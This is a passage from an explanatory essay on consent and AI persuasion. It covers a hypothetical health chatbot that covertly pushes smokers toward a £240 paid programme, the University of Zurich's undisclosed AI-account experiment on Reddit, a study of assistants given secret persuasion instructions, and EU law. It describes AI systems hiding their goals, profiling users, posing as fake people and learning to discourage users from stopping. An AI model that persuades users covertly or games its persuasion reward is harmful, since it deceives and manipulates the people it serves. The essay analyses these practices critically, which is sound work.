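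In the first part of the study, five postgraduate students played the chatbot, using a database of arguments. The rating for good reasons rose by an average of 0.35 points, statistically significantly more than the 0.08 for people who chatted with a bot about their holidays. It rose for 36% of the participants and fell for 12%. Two real chatbots, one using Wikipedia and one using the argument database, raised the rating by about 0.22 points, which was not significantly more than the holiday chat. None of the three significantly improved the ratings for intelligence or morality.

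Farag and colleagues found no strong correlation between participants becoming more open-minded and their ratings of the conversation, including how persuasive they found it. Designers who want to increase open-mindedness would therefore have to measure it directly. But a system rewarded for increasing it could raise its score by making the other side's reasons sound better than they are.

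## What the user has agreed to

A system that uses only true and relevant arguments and hides nothing can still wrong a user who never agreed to be persuaded. Other people ask for pressure they would normally resent, as when a smoker tells a friend to keep nagging. Whether persuasion wrongs someone depends on what they knew and what they agreed to, and one agreement can cover much less than a designer assumes.

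Suppose a smoker tells a health chatbot, "I want to stop smoking. Can you help?" The company that runs the chatbot sells a twelve-week programme for £240, and has set the chatbot's persuasion goal as getting users to join. A free public service works about as well. The chatbot asks a few friendly questions, infers that the smoker is afraid of gaining weight, and recommends the paid programme because it includes a diet plan. The smoker signs up.

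### Five separate agreements

| What a user can agree to | What the smoker's request shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a machine | They opened a chatbot, so they probably know | Nothing, if the company labels it clearly |
| Being persuaded at all | They want help, which may include encouragement | They may want only facts |
| The particular goal | They want to stop smoking | They don't know that the goal is to sell them a programme |
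| Use of personal data to choose arguments | They answered questions to get better advice | They don't know that their answers determine the sales pitch |
| Continuing after their view has moved | They agreed to start | Nobody has asked them since they decided to quit |

The difference between the smoker's goal and the company's is hard to notice at first, because much the same arguments serve both goals while the smoker is undecided about quitting. The goals require different arguments only when the smoker asks how to quit, and by then the smoker already has some trust in the chatbot.

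A user who agrees to share data for one purpose has not agreed to every other use of it. People who took the personality test in the tuition-fee study knew they were taking part in research. Customers who fill in the same questionnaire on a health site would expect their answers to improve the advice they get, and might refuse if told that the site would use those answers to find the most effective sales argument.

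A user whose belief in the goal has risen from 0.3 to 0.9 will readily agree to continue, partly because the system has already persuaded them. Their agreement still matters, since people often continue a course of treatment because the first sessions convinced them. But it cannot justify the arguments the system used before they gave it.

None of these agreements includes permission to lie. A smoker who says "use whatever works" has probably accepted one-sided arguments and emotional appeals, but not invented statistics about lung cancer.

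### Asking for information

Compare three things the smoker might type:

- "What are the ways to stop smoking, and how well do they work?"
- "Give me every reason to quit. I already know the reasons not to."
- "I'm about to buy cigarettes. Talk me out of it."

A smoker who makes the second or third request is inviting one-sided argument, and a chatbot that listed the pleasures of smoking would not help them. A smoker who makes the first request wants to make the comparison themselves, so a chatbot that leaves out the free service hasn't done what they asked. Any answer has to leave something out, but an adviser omits what matters little to the decision, whereas a persuader omits facts because they might change it.

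Slanted answers can persuade people who have only agreed to discuss a topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to talk to a chatbot about social media as part of a larger experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The chatbot was instructed either to present social media more positively or to give a balanced account of its pros and cons. Among 2,922 people, those who got the positive version were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media than those who got the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10. The researchers had chosen the topic, and no participant had asked to be persuaded.

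### Does stating the goal weaken the effect?

A company may fear that a chatbot which announces its goal will stop persuading people. The available trials bear on this only indirectly.

*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages shifted views by almost 10 points, and labelling them as AI-generated or as written by a human expert made no difference to how persuasive they were, although most participants believed the labels. Knowing that a machine wrote a message therefore seems to offer little protection, but the labels did not include the writer's aim.

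In one conversation in Velez and colleagues' main experiment, the chatbot openly argued against the participant's view. Participants rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher for "trying to persuade" them than a control group rated a chat about autumn, and it still changed their opinions considerably. So people can be persuaded even when they recognise the attempt. But these participants recognised it from the arguments as they read them, and no group read the same arguments without noticing it, so the experiment cannot show whether a warning beforehand would have reduced the arguments' effect.

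Other research suggests the opposite. Stock and colleagues cited earlier work in which explaining an influence strategy made it less successful. Velez and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison. According to its title, perceived political bias makes language models less persuasive.

These findings may be consistent. A user who learns the system's goal has a reason to discount claims that depend on trusting the speaker, but less reason to discount a fact they can check. They may also welcome the goal. Telling the smoker "I will try to get you to quit" should make the chatbot only slightly less persuasive, because the smoker wants to quit. Telling them "I will try to sell you a £240 programme" would probably reduce sales. If so, disclosure reduces persuasion most when the system's goal differs from the user's, which is also when the user most needs to be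 told.

A direct test would give two groups the same arguments and tell only one of them the goal in advance. Velez and colleagues found that an open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. If disclosure removed a quarter of that effect, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce this number.

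### Refusing from a menu

Consent also requires a way to refuse, and a menu of objections limits how a user can do so. In the tuition-fee dialogue, the menu had no option for someone who did not want to continue. A user could end the conversation by choosing only "none apply" options, but these recorded whether the user agreed with the system's statements.

A similar menu for the paid programme might list the price, the time it takes, fear of gaining weight and earlier failed attempts. The smoker may want to see other programmes, or may have wanted only information, and the menu lists neither. If they tick "too expensive" because it comes closest, the chatbot offers monthly payments. It treats their reluctance to be sold something as an obstacle to the sale, and the company records that they were worried about money.

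Letting users type freely does not solve this by itself. When Chalaguine and Hunter's tuition-fee chatbot found no suitable reply to a message, it gave a general argument for keeping the fees, so a user who typed "please stop trying to convince me" would probably have received another argument. A system has to distinguish three kinds of refusal from objections: "I don't want to discuss this", "just give me the facts" and "show me the alternatives".

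### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView told its users that researchers from the University of Zurich had experimented on them. Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers posted AI-generated replies from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025 to test whether the replies could change people's minds. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them.

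The accounts posed as ordinary members. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that they posted more than a thousand comments and that their invented identities included a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers compared replies based only on the original post, replies tailored to its author, and replies from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For the tailored replies, Vice's *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on reddit* describes a separate program that scanned the author's profile for personal information. The program inferred attributes such as age, gender and political orientation.

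The people who posted on the forum had agreed to more than most users of persuasion systems do, since they had chosen a topic and asked strangers to change their minds about it. But they expected to argue with people, because the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, and they had not agreed to let anyone profile them to choose arguments. The false identities also undermined the arguments, because a trauma counsellor's account of what helps patients is evidence only if the counsellor exists.

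Ben Lee, Reddit's top lawyer, condemned the experiment as immoral and illegal, and said Reddit might sue the researchers. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* also gives the researchers' defence that they had ethics approval, wanted to explore the threat from persuasive AI, and believed the benefits outweighed the risks. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, a statement for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research.

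Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes a university statement saying that the researchers decided not to publish their results. An early draft had reported that the AI comments changed minds several times as often as human ones. Without a published paper and data, other researchers cannot check this figure or whether the inferred attributes made any difference, so the experiment provides no reliable evidence on tailoring.

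The moderators disputed that the deception was necessary, pointing out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with the forum's data without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. The researchers had a scientific reason to work outside the laboratory, since people may respond differently when they don't know they are in a study. But the next such experiment tested hidden persuasion on people who had at least agreed to take part.

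### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez and colleagues built an AI assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the assistant without these instructions. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

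| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical number of words in the sentences naming basic income | 54 per conversation | 212 |

The hidden arguments had few chances to work. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added a news story and suggested questions about the economy to create more openings. Even among people who received an argument because of the instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.07 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings were no more persuaded than the rest.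 One or two passing sentences influence people much less than a whole conversation about a policy.

All participants had given informed consent to the study, and the consent form mentioned that they might encounter persuasive information. However, they did not know the assistant's goal or when it was pursuing it. In simulated conversations, the default model kept its instructions confidential when asked about them, so a suspicious participant would probably not have found out by asking. Participants who already used another AI assistant had also been invited to bring a summary of their preferences from it. The platform put this summary in the same prompt as the secret instructions, so information that people had supplied to make the assistant more convenient was available to the model when it argued with them.

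Consent to hidden persuasion matters even when the persuasion has little effect, because whether people agreed to something does not depend on how well it worked. A salesman who reads a customer's diary to find a weak spot has wronged them even if they buy nothing. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) makes the related point that most of the research measures how far attitudes change when people have to read the messages, and leaves aside whether they regard the outreach as legitimate.

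The small effect may also not carry over to other cases. Few people bring up basic income with a chatbot, but every smoker who asks for help to quit has raised the subject the company wants to discuss. That conversation will look more like the open one, except that the smoker doesn't know the goal. And if the estimate of 1 point were right, giving the same instructions to an assistant with 100 million users would change about a million people's positions, though the confidence interval also includes no effect.

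Users whose assistant had hidden instructions noticed something, but not enough to protect themselves. They rated the assistant slightly more biased and more persuasive than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Yet they trusted it about as much as the control group did and used it about as often during the eight weeks. Velez and colleagues point out that a company could therefore lose some of its users through hidden persuasion.

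Another of their results suggests that open persuasion may put users off even more. They generated openly persuasive replies to 437 messages that had received a hidden argument, then used a program trained on people's preferences to score both versions. The program scored the hidden version higher in 67% of cases. A company that trained its assistant to both persuade and please users might therefore end up with arguments that are harder to notice.

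### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban on harmful manipulation into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
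3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies even if the company does not intend the manipulation, including when a system learns manipulative techniques in training. This is a realistic risk for a chatbot rewarded for changing beliefs.

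The smoker's case clearly meets the first condition. It may meet the second if the chatbot presents itself as an adviser and gives a misleading picture of the options. On the third, the Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the available options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. The smoker did not know about the free service or that the chatbot was selling something.

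The fourth condition is probably not met. Paying £240 for a programme that works is a loss, but hardly a significant harm under the Commission's approach, which considers factors such as severity, duration, the number of people affected and their vulnerability. The harm could be significant if the programme were useless, if the company sold it to many people already in debt, or if smokers gave up an effective treatment to use it. A separate ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social and economic situation, but it also requires significant harm.

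One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban does not cover it because better health outweighs the temporary discomfort, and because the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence decisions "beyond promoting healthy habits". Selling a programme would be such an attempt. The Commission does not say whether the smokers had agreed to the technique, so a system can fall outside the ban without anyone's consent.

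The Commission gives consent more weight when it describes lawful persuasion. It says a persuasive system explains its objectives and how it works, and provides relevant and accurate information that people can evaluate freely. People know the system is trying to influence them and can choose whether to allow it. One example is a language course that uses subliminal techniques with the learners' informed agreement. This description comes close to an ethical standard for persuasion systems, but a system that falls short of it is not automatically illegal under Article 5, because the prohibition's other conditions must also be met.

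The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on interpretation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026 to add two bans on AI-generated sexual imagery. These have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The amendment did not change the wording of the ban on manipulation.

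Consumer law fits the smoker's case better because it prohibits misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm. The Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. A company could therefore break the law even if its chatbot stated only true facts about its programme.

### Disclosure and profiling

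Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact with people to design them so that users learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) shortly before that date. The duty covers only the first of the five agreements, so a chatbot that introduces itself as an AI health assistant meets it without mentioning the £240 programme.

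In the EU, the use of personal data falls mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under EU law, profiling means using information about a person to evaluate them or to predict things such as their interests or likely behaviour, so a chatbot that infers a fear of gaining weight from the smoker's answers is profiling them. The company needs a legal basis for this, such as free and informed consent. Using information about someone's health normally requires explicit consent or another special justification. The company also has to tell people what it uses their data for.

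Under the GDPR, users can ask for a copy of their personal data and have inaccurate data corrected. They can object at any time to profiling for direct marketing, and the company then has to stop. A stricter rule applies to fully automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly significant effects, which the choice of one argument over another will rarely have.

EU rules restrict targeting more tightly for political adverts than for commercial ones. They allow online political adverts to target people only with data collected from those people and with their explicit consent. They also forbid profiling based on sensitive data such as health or political opinions.

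The rules on profiling may change because a separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. It still had to go through the legislative process when the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reviewed the plans in July 2026.

### How a system could ask for consent

The health chatbot could begin by saying, "The company that runs me sells a stop-smoking programme. I can compare your options, including free ones, or I can try to persuade you to join ours. Which would you like?" The smoker would then know the chatbot's goal and the company's interest in it, and could refuse persuasion and still get the help they came for. If a user asks for information, the chatbot should compare the options by default.

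The chatbot could also show the part of the user model that affects its choices. A single line might be enough: "I'm recommending the diet plan because I think weight matters more to you than cost. Is that right?" A full list of 119 belief estimates would be useless to most people. Systems with an explicit user model can do this easily. ToMAP could show the user its predicted objections and agreement scores. A language model that is only instructed to persuade can also produce such an explanation, but nobody could be sure it describes how the model chose its argument.

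In the tuition-fee system's model, correcting an estimate would directly change what the system says. Suppose a chatbot using this model has two replies for a smoker, one about weight and one about cost, and 70% of people with similar answers rank weight above cost. If the smoker then says that cost matters more, the chatbot would switch from the weight reply to the cost reply.

| Reply | Concern score before the correction | Concern score after the correction |
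|---|---|---|
| The programme includes a diet plan | 0.7 | 0 |
| You can pay in monthly instalments | 0.3 | 1 |

If users believe both replies equally, the chatbot switches to the one about instalments. The correction makes the user model more accurate, but it also makes the sales pitch more persuasive. Control over the model helps users most if they can also delete an estimate or forbid the system to use it for persuasion. A smoker might let the chatbot use their fear of gaining weight to compare programmes, but forbid it to use that fear to sell them one.

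Users should see a way to stop at every step. When they use it, the chatbot should stop arguing but let the conversation continue. Designers also have to decide how a stop affects the training reward. If it counts as a failure, the system will learn to discourage people from stopping. If designers leave these dialogues out, the system can raise its average reward by driving away the people it is least likely to persuade. Basing the reward on the user's belief when they stop avoids rewarding the system for driving these people away and reduces the incentive to discourage stopping, though the system would still gain from delaying a stop if another argument might help.

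The chatbot should ask for the user's agreement again when its goal changes. If a smoker agreed to hear arguments for quitting and has now decided to quit, the chatbot has met the goal they agreed to. Arguing for a paid programme is a new goal, even though the subject is the same. The chatbot should ask before it starts arguing for the programme, because those arguments may influence the smoker's answer. If the decision is expensive, the company could wait until the next day to ask, and show the smoker any limits they set at the start, such as "free options first" or "don't try to frighten me".

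People may click through consent questions without reading them. A company can check this by asking users afterwards what the chatbot was designed to persuade them to do and what information it had about them. If many of those who clicked "agree" believe that it was only meant to persuade them to quit smoking, the company does not have their consent to sell them a programme.
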